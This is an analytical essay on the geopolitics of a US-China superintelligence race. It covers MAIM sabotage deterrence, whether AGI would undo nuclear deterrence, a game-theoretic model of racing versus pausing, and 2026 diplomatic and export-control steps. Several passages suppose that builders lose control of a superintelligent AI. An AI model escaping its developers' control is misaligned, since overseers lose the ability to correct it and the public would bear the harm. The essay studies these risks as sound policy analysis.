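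History mostly supports the sceptics, since no state has openly bombed the main strategic project of a large nuclear power. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme as evidence that states consider preventive attacks. But the United States did not carry them out, even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

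However, President Kennedy accepted a real risk of nuclear war over missiles in Cuba that changed the military balance much less than a superintelligence might. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think leaders might take a similar risk if they could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of opinion on how likely a preventive attack is, and Burdette's work at the low end. If Burdette is right, MAIM's threat of military attack is a bluff. MAIM would then depend on hackers and spies, who can probably delay a determined government but not stop it.

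Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later defended the idea, arguing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". In their view, sabotage may be unreliable, but trust between rivals is even less reliable. Their critics answer that governments have hardly tried to build trust.

### Would AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Much of this dispute depends on whether AI could make one country invincible. In September 2025 RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published a set of papers on the question, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The contributors agree that traditional arms control is weak, but disagree about nearly everything else.

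James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on why wars start, argues that AGI would not end the nuclear stalemate. If an AI could hack the enemy's launch system, he says, the enemy could disconnect it from outside networks. If an AI could build a perfect missile shield, the enemy could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon writes that it "would really be something" if an AI learned to catch every smuggler.

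He also points out that some things are hard to predict however clever the predictor is. A general who chooses his plan by tossing a coin in private cannot reveal it before the toss, because he does not know it yet. Nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on a real country's nuclear forces, so the attack has to work the first time. Parnas said the same about Reagan's missile shield.

Such an attack would have to be extremely reliable. If an attacker must destroy 100 separate launchers and has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99 per cent, it needs a success rate of about 99.99 per cent against each launcher. An AI might reach that figure in a simulation, but a president would have to trust that the simulation was accurate.

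Fearon concludes that the advantage of being first is too small to justify a frantic race or an attack on a rival's laboratories. He worries more about propaganda that sets citizens against one another and, like Joy, about individuals and small groups getting weapons of mass destruction. His answers to the imagined threats are not very comforting, however. If several governments hid nuclear bombs in each other's cities, they would still deter one another, but many of those bombs could be stolen or set off by mistake.

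Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, considers speed the main danger. He predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. He thinks competition is already making companies cut corners, and he fears a "flash war" in which automated forces escalate before anyone can stop them. Cold War governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, but the balance in AI can change within weeks or months. A state that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel an "imperative to strike first".

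Sarah Kreps of Cornell University argues almost the opposite. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows what anyone else has. A quick and fairly open race would shorten that period, she argues, and AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement. She expected full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, so she and Brundage were partly worrying about different futures.

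Kreps's argument relies heavily on her assumption that governments could observe one another's progress, but governments in a race usually have reasons to hide it. A fast, secret race would raise both Brundage's concern about speed and Kreps's concern about governments not knowing their rivals' progress.

Karl Mueller's contribution helps to reconcile the others by separating what AGI can do from what leaders believe it can do. Fearon is probably right that a disarming strike would fail, but a frightened government might still attack a rival's data centres because it believed the rival could carry out such a strike.

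### The case against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use that fear to argue against Aschenbrenner's plan. They say the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. If superintelligence is powerful enough to defeat a great power, its builders may be unable to control it. If they do control it, they may no longer need to answer to their own voters.

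They describe the contest as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises are worthless. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too. Inspectors and hotlines can therefore solve a trust dilemma, but not a prisoner's dilemma.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung group the dangers into losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI. They also doubt that there is much of a race yet. China does not, at least in public, clearly talk or act as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China its fairly advanced H200 chips under certain conditions, which would be odd if it saw itself in a desperate race. They fear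 that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

They suggest that countries share research on how to control AI, even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. No country benefits when its enemy loses control of a dangerous machine. But a method for making AI follow orders also makes it more useful to an army, so sharing that method would help a rival more than sharing information about nuclear locks did.

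Roussel and colleagues tried to calculate when two self-interested states would agree to pause. In their game, each state either races or pauses. A state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that wins after pausing has no such risk. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C.

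Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1), with little uncertainty about what it takes to build the machine. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one cheats and races, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent, but it also takes on the 15 per cent risk, so the contest is now worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, so neither state then gains by breaking a mutual pause. But a state that expects its rival to race will keep racing unless C is above about 8.9. Between those two values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the result depends on whether the states trust each other.

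The results change if one state is well ahead. The last column below applies the same formulas to a leading state that would win 88 per cent of the time if both states paused.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Two equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Both race or both pause | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
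| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A leader can be careful, but a follower that expects to lose anyway has more reason to gamble. If C is 2.5, only equal states could agree to pause. This is a problem for the idea that a large American lead would make everyone safer.

Sharing the benefits of AI would also make a pause easier to keep, because it would make the prize for winning smaller. If W is 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits, two equal states can sustain a pause once C exceeds about 0.8.

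The value of C depends on what leaders fear. In a winner-takes-all contest, a safe defeat scores zero in the model, so a leader who sincerely believed "Better dead than Red" would set C below zero and always race. Roussel and colleagues think that leaders' estimates of C are rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024. President Trump partly reversed that trend when he cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, though this does not affect the arithmetic.

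The game also makes a pause more attractive than a real moratorium would be. If both states pause, one of them still wins the whole prize with no risk of disaster, as in a slower contest with perfect precautions. A real moratorium might last for decades and give neither state a superintelligence. The game leaves out sabotage and war.

Patell and Guest consider what happens if the United States gets far ahead anyway. China might then fear "trampling", their word for using an overwhelming advantage to end another country's independence. To prevent a desperate Chinese attack, the United States would have to show in advance that it would not trample China.

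A promise alone is weak. The reward for breaking it could be so large that no ordinary penalty would matter, and the president who made it might leave office, or change his mind once he had the power. Patell and Guest therefore look for promises that are damaging or impossible to break. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, and changing who in government may use the most powerful systems.

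The United States could make preventive war less likely without reassuring China completely. If Chinese leaders think there is a 30 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the Americans would get it first and a 40 per cent chance that they would then use it to dominate China, the combined risk of domination is 6 per cent. American restraint that halved the last figure would reduce that risk to 3 per cent, which might be low enough to make war look like the worse option. Such restraint has a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace instead of to win a war, but it would be hard to sell in an election.

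### What Washington and Beijing have done

The American government has mostly talked about winning. In September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 29 September he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean any AI, so the accord covers less than its title suggests. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December 2026, describes the first deadlines. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

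Good auditors might make an accident less likely, but they would do nothing to reassure China, because the accord covers how American companies manage their risks and not what the American government may do with the results.

Both governments have meanwhile tightened their control over the technology. On 19 November a US rule took effect that closes a gap in the older chip controls, which had let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Advanced chips for data centres that supply Chinese companies with a lot of computing power now need a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

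China had proposed its own export controls on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad, but would not stop foreigners from using them through websites and apps. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which makes it fairly mild, since Chinese companies publish many of their best models.

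Chip controls of this kind may slow China down now but make its progress harder to measure later, which matters for any agreement. American, Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch companies make most of the world's advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so it is possible to estimate how many chips exist and who has them. Brundage warns that a separate Chinese supply chain would make this harder. The controls would also tend to widen the gap between the United States and China, and in the game a wide gap can tempt the follower to gamble.

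American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that Trump's government agreed to new safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told him that such talks would also give Washington a better idea of China's progress and weaknesses.

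China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later Xi made a state visit to Washington, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two sides had agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the American one uses "SI" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

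An incident channel is a modest but useful step. If a Chinese training run failed for no clear reason, Beijing could at least ask Washington about it before assuming sabotage. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December, there seems to have been no public report that the November round of talks had taken place.

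### Gubrud and the undefended data centre

Like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, Gubrud thought that any great power would act if a rival were gaining a decisive lead. But he expected nearly equal rivals to be tempted to strike first, whereas the three later writers expect vulnerable rivals to leave each other alone. Gubrud and the later writers can reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about what an attack destroys.

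In Gubrud's crowded ocean, each side's weapons are also the other side's targets. Whoever fires first destroys the machines that would have fired back, so waiting is dangerous. Under MAIM, the target is a computing project, and an attack on it would leave the victim's missiles, spies and hackers intact. If China wrecked an American data centre, the United States could still wreck a Chinese one. A first strike would therefore gain little, so the standoff could be stable.

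This difference may not last. MAIM works best while AI is valuable enough to fight over but not yet important in warfare. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI to become very good at cyberattacks, and the best hacking systems will probably run in the same large data centres that a rival wants to disable. Destroying those data centres would then also destroy much of the victim's ability to retaliate in kind, so each side would again have a reason to strike first. If AI turned out to be better at defending networks, the quiet forms of sabotage would stop working and only missiles would be left.

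The assumptions about time also differ. Gubrud imagined machines that copied themselves in fifteen minutes, which left no time to check a rumour. A large data centre takes many months to build, and a rival can photograph it from orbit. But if AI began to do its own research at ten times the present speed, a spy's report that arrived a month late would miss ten months' worth of progress at today's pace. Faster research would therefore force governments to act more on suspicion.

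MAIM also depends on large targets. Gubrud's assemblers could be anywhere, whereas today's most advanced AI comes from a few very large sites. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. A state that wanted to stop its rival would then have no particular site to bomb and would have to threaten the whole country.

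Equality means something different in each argument. Gubrud was thinking of equal arsenals, where a small advantage in timing could decide a battle. MAIM depends on equal exposure to sabotage, and a country well behind in AI could still wreck the leader's data centres. The game by Roussel and colleagues suggests that two states with equal capability can get stuck in a race but can also keep a pause going. Trust decides which happens, and it would be hard to build while each side was sabotaging the other's computers.

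Gubrud's warning and MAIM may also apply to different periods. MAIM covers the years before anyone has superintelligence, while Gubrud's crisis begins after both sides have built what advanced AI made possible. Successful sabotage would only postpone that crisis. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the standoff should not last for decades and want to end it through mutual inspection, which is close to the voluntary transparency that Gubrud proposed in 1997. He thought governments had to set this up before a crisis. Inspections would be harder to start after an attack on a data centre, because the country attacked would be looking for saboteurs.
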